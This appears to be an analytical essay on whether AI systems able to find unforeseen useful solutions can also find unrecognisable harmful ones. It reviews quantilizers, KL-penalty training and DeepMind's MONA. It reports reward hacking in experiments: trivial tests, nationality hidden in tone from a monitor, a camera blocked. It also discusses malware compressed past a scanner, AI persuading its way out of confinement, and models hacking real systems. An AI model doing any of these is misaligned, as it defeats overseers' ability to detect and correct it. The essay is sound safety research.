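|---|---|---|
| Open | The task | 8% |
| Closed | The task and five possible solutions | 30% |
| Hindsight | The same list and the AI's choice | 55% |

Naming the solution on a short list accounts for the rise from 8% to 30%, and hindsight for the further rise to 55%. If the researchers had asked only the third group, they would have concluded that the solution was easy to foresee.

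To score the closed test, they can use the *Brier score*. For each solution on the list, they take the probability as a decimal, subtract 1 if the solution is the AI's and 0 if it is not, and square the result. The score is the sum, so lower is better. If the group's average probabilities are 30% for the true solution and 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% for the others, the score is

0.7² + 0.25² + 0.2² + 0.15² + 0.1² = 0.625

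Someone guessing blindly would give each solution 20% and score 0.80, while someone certain of the right answer would score 0. The engineers therefore did only a little better than blind guessing.

Over 50 or 100 such tasks, the researchers could check whether the AI chose about one in ten of the solutions that the engineers rated at 10%. They could also count how often the AI's choice was missing from every engineer's list. That count may be more useful to a safety team than the closed scores, because in practice the team isn't given a short list that includes the dangerous solution.

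## How the argument fares under each sense

The usefulness-danger argument uses "foreseen" or "unforeseen" four times in its three premises: transformative tasks need unforeseen solutions, a system that finds unforeseen useful solutions can find unforeseen harmful options, and precautions stop only foreseen options. For the conclusion to follow, "unforeseen" has to mean the same thing for the solutions that transformative tasks need as for the useful solutions the system finds. The harmful options also have to be unforeseen in the sense that lets them get past precautions. With four senses available, there are 256 ways to read the argument. Only 16 meet both conditions, and only four of those use one sense throughout. (A few more readings work because one sense implies another.)

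The table judges each premise under each sense. For a harmful option, "recognize" means being able to tell that it would do harm.

| "Unforeseen" means that… | Premise 1: transformative tasks need unforeseen solutions | Premise 2: a system that finds them can find unforeseen harmful options | Premise 3: precautions stop only foreseen options |
|---|---|---|---|
| the designers did not think of it | Almost certainly true of the details | Often true, even of weak systems | False |
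| experts would have thought it unlikely | Plausible for some tasks, unproven for most | Probably true of general-purpose systems, false of some narrow ones | False |
| no human could think of it and grasp it | No good evidence | Untested, since nobody has shown that such a system exists | False, though people would struggle to know what a precaution covers |
| people could not recognize it on inspection | True of many tasks, including ordinary ones | Plausible where people understand the domain poorly | True of approval by inspection, false of other precautions |

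If the observers are the designers, premise 1 is true but uninformative. Nobody who builds an AI to cure cancer will have thought of every molecule it proposes. But the designers may have anticipated the same solution under a broader description, such as testing many variants of a known drug.

It is harder to show that transformative tasks need solutions experts would call unlikely. AI has found such solutions, including refutations of hypotheses most theorists believed, but those results have not transformed the world. Some tasks that would change a great deal, such as ending malaria, may mainly need more money and labor for methods experts already recommend. The claim that transformative tasks need solutions no human could conceive has even less support, because nobody has shown that any useful solution is beyond every human.

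Recognition on inspection raises a different problem, which is that premise 1 is already true of ordinary medicine. Nobody can tell by looking at a new drug whether it will cure anyone. Companies deal with this by testing a drug on a few people before they sell it to millions.

### Three solutions compared

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose model GPT-6.2 had designed small proteins meant to bind to a chosen target protein, as many drugs do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes laboratory tests on five targets. The model designed the shapes, and specialized programs supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked the candidates. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), 35 of the 322 designs tested (10.9%) bound to their targets, with at least one success for each target. The original paper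 on RFdiffusion, a program made for protein design, had reported 19%.

Nobody could have predicted the exact sequences. A chain of 60 amino acids has about 10^78 possible sequences, since each position can hold any of 20. But OpenAI had asked for small binding proteins, and a specialist could probably have described their general form. A chemist could also follow the approach. For a target called IL-7Rα, the model first proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that fit. But people could not tell a good design by looking at it, because nearly nine out of ten failed even after the specialized programs had screened them.

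The fast algorithm for 3-SAT, which refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), was a much bigger surprise. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, called it the biggest he had seen in 20 years, according to another Chinese report, 新智元's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026). Most outside experts had expected the opposite result, but they could understand the algorithm once they had a readable proof.

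Anthropic's model wrote 14 million tokens, or word fragments, to find its own version of the algorithm. That is roughly 10 million words, which would take about 700 hours to read at 250 words a minute, but checking the algorithm doesn't require reading all of them.

The third solution is a hypothetical from *AGI Ruin*, in which Yudkowsky imagines an AI that emails DNA sequences to companies that make the corresponding proteins. The AI bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they form a tiny factory that builds further machines. He offers this as a lower bound on what a hostile superintelligence could do.

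People can conceive of the outline, since Yudkowsky has published it. Nobody has a working design, so any score for the details is a guess. The protein results suggest that inspectors would learn little from examining a design. If ten new proteins had to work together, and each had an independent 10.9% chance of working, only about one design in four billion would succeed. An AI that succeeded on its first attempt would need to know far more about proteins than GPT-6.2 does, and its inspectors would presumably lack that knowledge too.

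| Solution | Designer-expected? | Expert-predictable? | Humanly conceivable? | Recognizable on inspection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein binder | In outline, yes; exact sequence, no | In outline, probably; exact sequence, no | Yes, with a computer for the calculations | No, but a laboratory test shows whether it binds |
| 3-SAT algorithm | Apparently not | No for the typical expert, though Ryan Williams had doubted a stronger hypothesis | Almost certainly | Yes, for specialists with a readable proof and enough time |
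| Nanotechnology | In outline, yes for anyone who has read the essay; details, no | Unknown in outline; details, no | In outline, yes; details, unknown | Probably not |

The 3-SAT algorithm overturned a consensus, but Szeider's calculation shows that it has no advantage on any formula a computer could store. The binders surprised people less but have more practical use. Two hand-picked results cannot establish a pattern, but they count against treating surprise as a measure of usefulness.

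### How the meaning can shift

The evidence that AI finds unforeseen solutions is strongest when the surprised people are designers or experts. Karl Sims did not expect his simulated creatures to fall over, and hardly any theorist expected a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. But the most alarming version of premise 2 is about what Yudkowsky calls "magic", harmful options that people would not recognize even if they saw them. Anyone who supports premise 1 with stories of surprised designers and then draws a conclusion about magic is using "unforeseen" in two different senses.

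One could make the change of sense explicit by adding the premise that any system able to surprise its designers can also find harmful options nobody would recognize. The argument would then be valid, but the premise is false. The evolved tic-tac-toe player won by crashing its opponents, which its designers had not planned, but any programmer could understand the trick within minutes.

Yudkowsky moves from one sense to the other on the grounds that the AI must know a fact that people lack. But people can learn a missing fact, as theorists did when they studied the 3-SAT algorithm. His reason is better for plans that act on the world because, unlike theorems, they have side effects. Someone can learn exactly how a plan reaches its goal and still not know what else it will do.

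His standard of understanding may be too strict, though. He writes that if people can fully understand "all the effects" of an AI's actions beforehand, the AI must be much weaker than humans in that domain. But nobody can list all the effects of a new road or a tax cut, even when people designed it. Someone deciding whether to go ahead needs to know only that the effects do not include a disaster.

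### The person who has to approve the output

The argument is stronger with a single observer, and the best choice is the *approver*, the person or group whose consent the system needs before its output takes effect. The approver makes the last judgment that can prevent the harm. It hardly matters that a plan surprised the designers if the approver understands it, and an expert who was never consulted can't make up for an approver who doesn't. The definition also has to state how much time the approver has, what they know, and what explanations, outside advice and small trials they can get before deciding.

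With this observer, the argument becomes:

1. Transformative tasks need outputs whose safety the approver cannot judge beforehand.
2. A system that can find useful outputs of this kind can also find harmful ones.
3. No other precaution stops those harmful outputs.

Therefore a system that can carry out transformative tasks can do serious harm despite the approver.

The approver could refuse every output they cannot judge, but if premise 1 is true, that would mean giving up the transformative tasks. The approver may also be wrong about which outputs they can judge, and so approve a harmful plan that looks harmless.

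When a system acts on its own, people may give their last approval before it does anything. In the 2026 hacking exercises, nobody approved the models' individual actions. By starting a run, people in effect approved everything the model might do during it, which is much harder to judge than one finished plan.

Whether premise 1 holds now depends on the task and the deadline. After OpenAI released a large batch of proofs in October 2026, Gasarch wrote in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that most of the papers, and perhaps all, were hard to read even for experts. He predicted that people would understand the proofs, fix them where necessary and write readable versions, but that this would take time. Mathematicians can wait, but an operator who must decide by Friday whether to carry out an AI's plan cannot, so an output that one person can safely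 approve may be impossible for another to judge. Better writing can shorten the wait. For example, Claude produced a clearer version of the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture when Fortnow asked for one.

Another reason premise 1 is false for transformative tasks in general is that many can be tried on a small scale first. A cure for a common cancer would change millions of lives, but doctors could first give it to a hundred patients. Yudkowsky's example of destroying all GPUs could not be tested this way. He points out that nobody would get a thousand failed attempts, because other people would notice, and that the machines would have to operate in an extremely complicated open environment. An approver could test parts of such a system in a laboratory, but not the whole operation. Premise 1 is therefore plausible for pivotal acts of this kind.

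### Useful work before incomprehensible work

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano says he thinks AI systems will have a transformative effect through their speed and low cost, well before they need a superhuman understanding of most of the world. They might also build scientific knowledge through experiments and explicit reasoning, much as human scientists do, even if their minds are very different. An approver could then judge their work as scientists already judge one another's.

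An approver who can judge each piece of work could still receive too much to review. A small team can't read a thousand reports a day, even if each one is clear. The team could use AI to sort the reports and look for mistakes, but it would then have to decide how far to trust that AI.

Christiano has narrowed one of his claims. He originally wrote that AI systems could make human contributions to alignment research obsolete while still being worse than people in many ways. After a commenter called that a high bar, he agreed that the claim was incorrect. He still thought the systems might contribute a lot compared with humans, while leaving plenty for humans to add.

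The usual reply is that such help may be inadequate and come too late. Yudkowsky expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading developer can. Christiano concedes that AI will probably take years rather than decades to go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition, and that there is a real chance it will take only months. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* adds that developers may struggle to stop at a system that can do research on its own but is not yet significantly more competent than people.

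The outcome depends on which kind of research AI speeds up most. Suppose, with invented figures, that making advanced AI safe would take 30 years of work at the unaided human pace, and that without help from AI, developers would need 10 years to get from AI whose research humans can check to AI whose research humans can't. If AI makes safety research ten times as fast and leaves other AI research alone, the safety work takes three years and finishes seven years before developers reach the second kind of AI.

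But if AI also makes the other research ten times as fast, the 10 years shrink to one. In that year the safety researchers do 10 years' worth of work, exactly as much as they would have done without any AI. In general, the amount of safety work they finish is

W × s/c

Here W is the time available at the human pace, s is how many times faster safety research becomes, and c is how many times faster the other research becomes. In this example s would have to be at least three times c, so speeding up both equally would not help, however large the speed-up.

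Christiano writes that AI is accelerating both, so his objection does not settle whether the help will be enough. The help would be enough if safety research gained more than the rest, or if people held the rest back. He mentions that AI could help demonstrate the danger convincingly, which might persuade governments or companies to slow down. A slowdown would lower c or lengthen W. A pause of 20 years would give the safety researchers in the example enough time even without AI.

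### Whether search ability carries over

Premise 2 links useful solutions to harmful options, but the two may lie in different domains. An AI that designs better batteries would threaten its operators only if its ability extended to something like breaking into computers or deceiving people.

Yudkowsky expects capability to extend to new tasks because very different tasks raise the same basic questions about what the world is like, how to find out more about it, and which outputs would change it in a given way. A system with wrong answers to these questions makes wrong predictions, and training corrects those answers whatever the task is. He thinks a relatively simple structure explains why general intelligence exists, and points out that humans have walked on the Moon although evolution selected their ancestors only for having descendants. Christiano accepts part of this, and thinks an AI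 will learn an accurate model of its environment and of what its actions lead to more reliably than it will learn a habit of being nice.

AlphaZero is a counterexample to premise 2 as originally worded. As Yudkowsky mentions, it surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, so it can find useful solutions that experts did not foresee. But it searches only legal moves, and its model of the world consists of the rules of the game. A person desperate to win could bribe the opponent or secretly move a stone. AlphaZero could not find either strategy, however much computing power it had, unless somebody changed both its model and the actions it can search over.

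A narrow system can still be dangerous within its own domain. A program that designs proteins to block a receptor uses the same method whether blocking that receptor treats a disease or stops a person's breathing, so the user only has to name a different target to get a harmful protein. Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars fits this case well because the useful and harmful problems are almost the same.

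General-purpose models further support premise 2. In MotifBench, a computer benchmark, systems design proteins around a required feature. According to 凤凰网, 43.7% of the designs by OpenAI's newest internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. So a general-purpose model can now rival a program that specialists built for this one job. The Claude models are just as wide-ranging. One refuted ETH, and others broke into real companies' systems during hacking exercises.

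These results show that useful and harmful skills occur in the same family of systems. They do not show that one skill produced the other, because developers train such models on many subjects. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) gives an example of skill transferring to a closely related problem. A staff member asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Claude did not prove it, but unexpectedly improved a long-standing lower bound on the fraction of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis. To test whether skill also transfers to less related tasks, researchers could train a model on mathematics alone and then measure how well it breaks into computers.

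The origin of a model's skills matters to people who hope to build a model with only the useful ones, but people about to run an existing model need not care about it. One commenter on Christiano's post tentatively took Yudkowsky to mean that these builders face a dilemma if they train a system on weak, safe tasks. On this reading, the system will either be too weak to build nanotechnology or have learned the general core of intelligence, in which case it will kill them when they ask it to build it.

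Christiano expects developers to proceed more gradually, by training models on smaller tasks with quick feedback and combining the models' abilities in large projects. Many people would take part at first, and an approver could check the intermediate results. He also thinks AI could surpass people at research before it surpasses them at persuasion, since developers would train it mostly for research and give it tools for that work. If so, for a time AI could find solutions that experts had missed but could not easily talk its operators into a bad decision. He holds this view tentatively and says persuasion could easily come first.

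### Blocking a whole class of options

Premise 3 is false as originally worded because people can block an option without having thought of it. A locked door stops a stranger from stealing the silver or reading the mail, even if the owner never thought of either. A precaution is complete if it blocks every harmful option open to the system, and people can sometimes know that it does without being able to list those options. For the system to remain useful, the precaution must also leave at least one good solution open.

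A defender of premise 3 could say that the owner foresaw all these strangers under the description "somebody gets in through the door". That would make premise 3 true, but premise 2 would then have to be about harmful options that nobody had foreseen even under a coarse description. Such options must be rare, since people have already thought of "the AI does something harmful over the internet" and "the AI manipulates its operators". The level of detail can therefore change during the argument, just as the observer can.

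The more serious objection is that people may draw the boundaries of the class in the wrong place. The owner who locks the door may not know that the house has a coal chute. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit relied on parts of the chip that were not connected to the main circuit, so an engineer who assumed that components affect each other only through wires could not have isolated those parts by cutting wires.

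Yudkowsky's nanotechnology would create a similar difficulty for companies that make DNA to order. Many of them compare orders with sequences known to be dangerous, which would miss the DNA for a harmful protein if it resembled none of those sequences. Checking the customer's identity covers a wider class of dangerous orders. But the AI in his story could bribe or persuade an ordinary person to place the order, and that person might pass the check.

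Human minds may be the hardest domain to close off. Yudkowsky thinks a much smarter AI could probably escape even if people only looked at its outputs, because the operators "are not secure systems". An AI in a sealed room with one screen can only act through the person reading the screen, and psychologists cannot say with any confidence what options that leaves. Yudkowsky does not object to covering a class of problems without listing each one. When he discusses studying dangerous behavior in weaker systems first, he agrees that anticipating a "superset" of the later problems would help, and doubts only that researchers could do it.

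A weaker version of premise 3 therefore survives: people who do not know a domain's rules cannot be sure of blocking every harmful option while leaving a useful one. This is plausible for persuasion but much less so for computer networks, which people built and can inspect. The designers of the 2026 hacking exercises chose a suitable class of options to block, everything that requires the internet, but failed because the connection was open.

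Limits on information are among the most dependable precautions, because they hold however clever the system is. Suppose a system can send its operators only one yes-or-no bit a day. The DNA for a protein of 300 amino acids has 900 letters, or 1,800 bits at two bits per letter, so the system would need almost five years to spell out a protein of that length, whether the protein was harmful or cured a disease.

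## Restricting an AI to solutions people would have anticipated

Some researchers have proposed restricting an AI to solutions that people might have chosen or would approve in advance. Such a rule could block harmful options that nobody has listed. But designers cannot apply it until they decide whose judgment counts, and that decision affects how safe the system is and how much it can do.

### Quantilizers

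Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed in 2015 that an AI should choose at random among good actions instead of searching for the best one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with searching for the best action using the example of a program that has to make money on the stock market. If the program maximizes its profits, it has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

Taylor's alternative, a *quantilizer*, starts from a *base distribution*, which gives a probability for each possible action, such as how likely a person would be to take it. The designers also choose a fraction q. The system then takes three steps:

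1. It ranks the actions by how well it expects them to score.
2. It keeps the highest-scoring actions whose probabilities add up to q.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

With q = 1, a quantilizer imitates people. As q shrinks, it behaves more like a maximizer, though it never takes an action that people would have no chance of taking. In MIRI's example, an AI that has to reduce cancer rates might find that giving people another fatal illness scores well. If people would hardly ever do this, a quantilizer is unlikely to do it either.

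The safety guarantee follows from the third step. Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The kept probabilities add up to q, so the system divides each of them by q to make them add up to 1. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If c(a) is the harm that action a does, which cannot be negative, then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a)

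The expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if the system imitated people, so with q at 10%, it is at most ten times as much. The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

Suppose, with invented figures, that experts would propose a particular useful solution with probability 1 in 10,000 and cause a particular disaster with probability 1 in 10 million. To pick the solution reliably, the quantilizer needs q to be about 1 in 10,000. The probability of the disaster is then at most 10,000 times 1 in 10 million, or 1 in 1,000. It reaches that limit if the disastrous actions score higher than everything else, in which case a maximizer would be certain to take one of them.

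Now suppose that the solution's probability, q, is only 1 in a billion. The bound on the disaster's probability is then a billion divided by 10 million, or 100, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 1. In general, the bound is the probability of the disaster divided by the probability of the solution, both under the base distribution, so it is useful only if the people in that distribution are much more likely to find the solution than to cause the disaster.

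Both probabilities depend on who these people are:

| Base distribution | Chance of proposing the solution | Chance of causing the disaster | Bound on the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | None |
| Experts | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Experts with a year to think | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| The same, if the year also gives them more dangerous ideas | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

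A year of thought makes the system a hundred times safer in the third row, because the designers can use a larger q. In the last row, it makes the system ten times less safe than with experts who had no extra time.

Designers could build an approximate quantilizer by drawing many actions from a model of people and using the one that scores best. With 10,000 draws, a solution that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of appearing on each draw turns up at least once about 63% of the time. Raising this to 95% takes about 30,000 draws, which also raises the bound on the probability of the disaster to 3 in 1,000.

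Finding out how likely people are to cause the disaster would be much harder. To be 95% confident that the probability is no more than 1 in 10 million, somebody would have to watch about 30 million decisions without seeing the disaster once. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an entry on a forum about rationality and AI, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a design people could build.

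### Where the quantilizer's bound stops helping

The guarantee weakens quickly if the system quantilizes each of many decisions separately. With q at one half, no single decision becomes more than twice as likely, but a particular series of 20 decisions can become about a million times as likely. Taylor imagines a program that buys or sells one share every minute, with a base distribution of 50% for each. Another computer records the trades as zeros and ones, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. The trades could encode a hostile AI, although each one looks ordinary. Quantilizing the whole series at once would restore the original bound but leave the system far less freedom in each trade.

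Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) examines what designers must assume about the effects they left out of the score. Carey supposes that people may forget to write down a kind of failure that they rarely commit themselves. If the missing effects can only be bad, no other method gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. If they can be enormously good or bad, only plain imitation gives any guarantee. Some ordinary actions might have large hidden harms that equally large hidden benefits from other actions normally cancel out, and a quantilizer could keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones.

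A very accurate model of people can also leave the quantilizer with almost nothing to choose from. If the model can predict that a particular engineer will order steel pipe on Tuesday, it gives that action a probability near 100%. The designers could instead ask what the engineer might have done after a different conversation, or if the options had come in a different order. But they would have to decide which variations to include, so they would still be choosing the observer.

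Even a suitable base distribution does not quite measure foreseeability, because it gives the probability that people would take an action themselves. Google's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for AlphaGo's move 37 is a probability of this kind. If a quantilizer's base distribution were the moves of the strong online players behind that estimate, it could play move 37 reliably only with q at about 1 in 10,000 or less.

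### Staying close to a policy people trust

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Developers of language models usually begin with a *base policy*, a model that has learned to predict human text, and then use reinforcement learning to raise its reward. To prevent the result from becoming too strange, they often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy. If π is the new policy, β the base policy and r the reward, training maximizes

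E[r] − λ × KL(π‖β), where KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/β(a))

E[r] is the expected reward under the new policy, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The second term is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how different the two policies are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the base policy gives an action a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the new policy always takes it, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If the base policy gives the action zero probability and the new policy ever takes it, the divergence is infinite, so any limit on the divergence rules the action out.

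Developers can also set a fixed budget for how far the policy diverges from the base distribution. This is a weaker safeguard than a quantilizer, because it limits an average rather than the increase in each action's probability. If the disaster has a base probability of 1 in 10 million, a policy with a budget of 10 nats could cause it about 66% of the time. A quantilizer with the same divergence (q of about 1 in 22,000) could cause it at most 0.22% of the time.

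Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) add in *MONA* that this distance is not directly related to how dangerous, surprising or hard to supervise a policy is.

### When the trusted policy is only a prediction

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) found a deeper problem, which is that developers trust people but measure a new policy's distance from a model that predicts people. Suppose people would never do a certain thing, but the model gives it a 1% chance because it has too little evidence to rule it out. A new policy that does it 1% of the time can be identical to the model and still be infinitely far from the people.

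Cohen and colleagues argue that this is likely to happen in new situations, in four steps:

1. A careful predictor must give some probability to actions that people would never take, because it does not know enough to exclude them.
2. Reinforcement learning can find these actions and make them common.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are often simple to describe.
4. A careful predictor is especially reluctant to rule out simple behavior.

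They prove a version of this for an ideal predictor that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. For any hypothesis about how people behave, there is another that predicts the same behavior until some new event, such as the first day of 2030, and then predicts that people will do whatever earns the most reward. If the second hypothesis's program is 20 bits longer, the predictor gives it about a millionth as much weight. Data from before 2030 cannot lower that ratio, because both hypotheses predict the same behavior until then. On that day, the new policy can switch to maximizing reward and incur a single penalty of about 20 bits, or 14 nats.

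More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues show that this happens extremely slowly. They compare it to the experience of self-driving car companies, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The proof concerns a predictor that nobody could run, so the researchers also tested an ordinary language model, Mixtral, with one copy playing a teacher and another a student. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies were, and the teacher's reward depended on that score. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and each empty reply got a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher used most of its budget to start this pattern and needed almost none to continue it.

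With 10 nats, the teacher was often silent but could not stay silent as reliably. A 10-nat budget lets the teacher always do something that the base policy does in only one of about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly ignore a student like this. When another language model compared pairs of conversations, it preferred the original Mixtral to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

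The experiment supports most of the argument, but not the third step. Silence scored well, but that is not why it is simple. The harm was also minor. Still, the experiment shows that a fairly tight budget can allow behavior very unlike people's.

The same problem affects quantilizers that use a learned model of people. In the earlier example, experts had a 1 in 10 million chance of causing the disaster. If the model is less certain about what experts would do and puts that chance at 1 in 100,000, the upper bound on the quantilizer's chance of causing the disaster, with q at 1 in 10,000, rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. What counts as anticipated now depends on the model, and its uncertainty is treated as if it were something people might do.

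Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic predictor. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any account of people's behavior that is still plausible, so an action gets a probability of zero if even one of these accounts has people never taking it. The probabilities may therefore add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the system stops and asks a person for help. As long as the true account is among the plausible ones, a system that stays close to this predictor stays at least as close to the people themselves.

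Nobody yet knows a practical way to build such a predictor. Requests for help should become rare over time, but the need for them never quite disappears. The researchers also accept that any rule against radically inhuman behavior could limit what a superhuman system achieves, but they expect it to allow "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

### Rewarding what an overseer can foresee

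MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a training method from Google DeepMind. An overseer judges each action by what it seems likely to achieve, not by whether a person would have done the same, and the AI learns nothing from what happens later.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training makes an action more likely if the rewards that follow it are high, including rewards many steps later. An early action can therefore become common because it sets up a trick that nobody noticed. MONA works differently:

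1. The system takes an action, and may get an immediate reward r^I.
2. The overseer estimates how much the action helps with the rest of the task, without seeing its actual consequences, and gives an approval reward r^A.
3. Training makes the action more or less likely based only on r^I + r^A.
4. The process repeats for the next action, whose rewards have no effect on the earlier one.

In an invented example, an AI writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The tests earn 0.9 for being correct, whether they are thorough or trivial. The program then earns 0.6 if the tests are thorough and 1.0 if they are trivial. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the test-writing step on the total reward, which is 1.5 with thorough tests and 1.9 with trivial ones, so it favors trivial tests. MONA trains that step only on the 0.9 that the tests earn either way, so it gives the AI no reason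 to prefer trivial tests.

Farquhar and colleagues tried something very similar with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but overly simple tests. Its programs passed these tests but did badly on better ones the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. The researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, so that it would have room to improve. This makes the result harder to apply to normal training.

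In another test, the model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced a model that hid the information in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. The monitor did not detect this. The model trained with MONA did not hide the information, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

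The last test, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so the agent should get credit for only one. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push in both. With MONA, it pushed in one box and stopped. Letting the agent learn from rewards a few steps ahead made it better at the task but also more likely to block the camera.

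The overseer in these tests did not have to recognize the trick. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an AI that earns money by sending malicious software, while a scanner checks its outgoing code. Ordinary training might teach it to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, even an overseer who had never thought about hidden code would give compression no extra approval unless they saw some benefit in it.

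However, MONA does not prevent a trick that takes a single step, such as writing a program that stores the expected answer to each test. The system also still has a reason to make an action look better to the overseer than it is. The researchers advise designers to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. Even then, the overseer may be mistaken about the situation. In the 2026 hacking exercises, an overseer who believed the network was isolated would probably have approved breaking into what looked like the next fictional company.

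### Choosing MONA's overseer

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce the approval reward. In the most cautious, the overseer approves an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves, which excludes any plan the overseer could not carry out. A less strict overseer asks whether the action seems useful if the AI does the rest, which is closer to the researchers' main experiments.

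The overseer could also consult a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. This would allow cleverer plans, but it could bring the trick back. In the loan test, traders might notice that the summary gave away the applicant's nationality and correctly bet that the decision would score well. The overseer would then reward the summary without knowing why the traders expected a high score. So a better-informed forecaster is not always safer, unless it also reports what it has noticed.

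Approval that depends on actual results is even riskier. In one experiment, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result as approval. The AI soon learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy. If the overseer waits for the real outcome and rewards every earlier step accordingly, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

A small follow-up study, Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), suggests that replacing a perfect overseer may be difficult. Heath first checked the data Google DeepMind had released. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of games. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never blocked the camera and completed the task properly in 99.9% of games. Heath then used simple learned models as overseers. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it completed the task properly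 only 11.9% of the time.

This is weak evidence that learned overseers are safe, since an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. It is also weak evidence that they are useless, because Heath's runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might produce either a competent agent or one that blocks the camera.

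### What each rule gives up

In a blog post about MONA, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe its aim as agents whose long-term plans "follow strategies that humans can predict". But the overseer only has to see why an action would help once the AI has proposed it, not predict the action itself. That makes MONA's standard closer to recognition on inspection than to expert prediction.

| Rule | Observer | Sense of "foreseen" | What it gives up |
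|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | The people in the base distribution | Expert-predictable, if they are experts and would take the action themselves often enough | Solutions these people would almost never choose |
| Closeness to a learned imitation | A model that predicts people | Predictable to the model, including some things no person would do | Solutions too far from the model's predictions |
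| Closeness to a pessimistic imitation | All plausible models of the people | Expert-predictable, if they are experts and every plausible model allows for the action | The same, and the ability to act without asking for help |
| MONA | The overseer | Recognizable on inspection, one step at a time | Plans whose early steps look pointless to the overseer |

None of these rules requires the designers to have thought of a solution, unless the designers are also the observers.

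MONA can do better than imitation. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the resulting policy performs at least as well as the expert. They think the policy could become superhuman, but would find it difficult or impossible to learn a move like AlphaGo's move 37, because that move's benefits surprised people. In their experiments, the reward that MONA gave up came from cheating, so the results do not measure how many good but incomprehensible strategies it would lose. They do not recommend using MONA for current systems, whose mistakes people can usually still detect and correct.

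The loss also depends on what counts as one action. With small proteins like those that GPT-6.2 designed, people would almost never pick a particular sequence, so no useful quantilizer could choose among exact sequences. But a specialist might well propose making 50 designs with a computer and testing them in a laboratory, and a quantilizer could choose that plan with a fairly large q. Its guarantee would then depend on how often specialists cause harm with such plans, and would not cover a new design program that produced more dangerous molecules than the specialists' programs do.

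The fast algorithm for 3-SAT would have been a harder case for MONA. An overseer who shared the consensus that no such algorithm existed would probably have given little approval to early steps toward finding one. But if the AI wrote the whole proof as a single action, it could be rewarded as soon as the proof checker Lean verified the proof, and the overseer would not have to foresee anything. No such checker exists for a plan to change the world, so the overseer would have to approve the plan in smaller steps, and each step would have to make sense before anyone knew how the plan would end.
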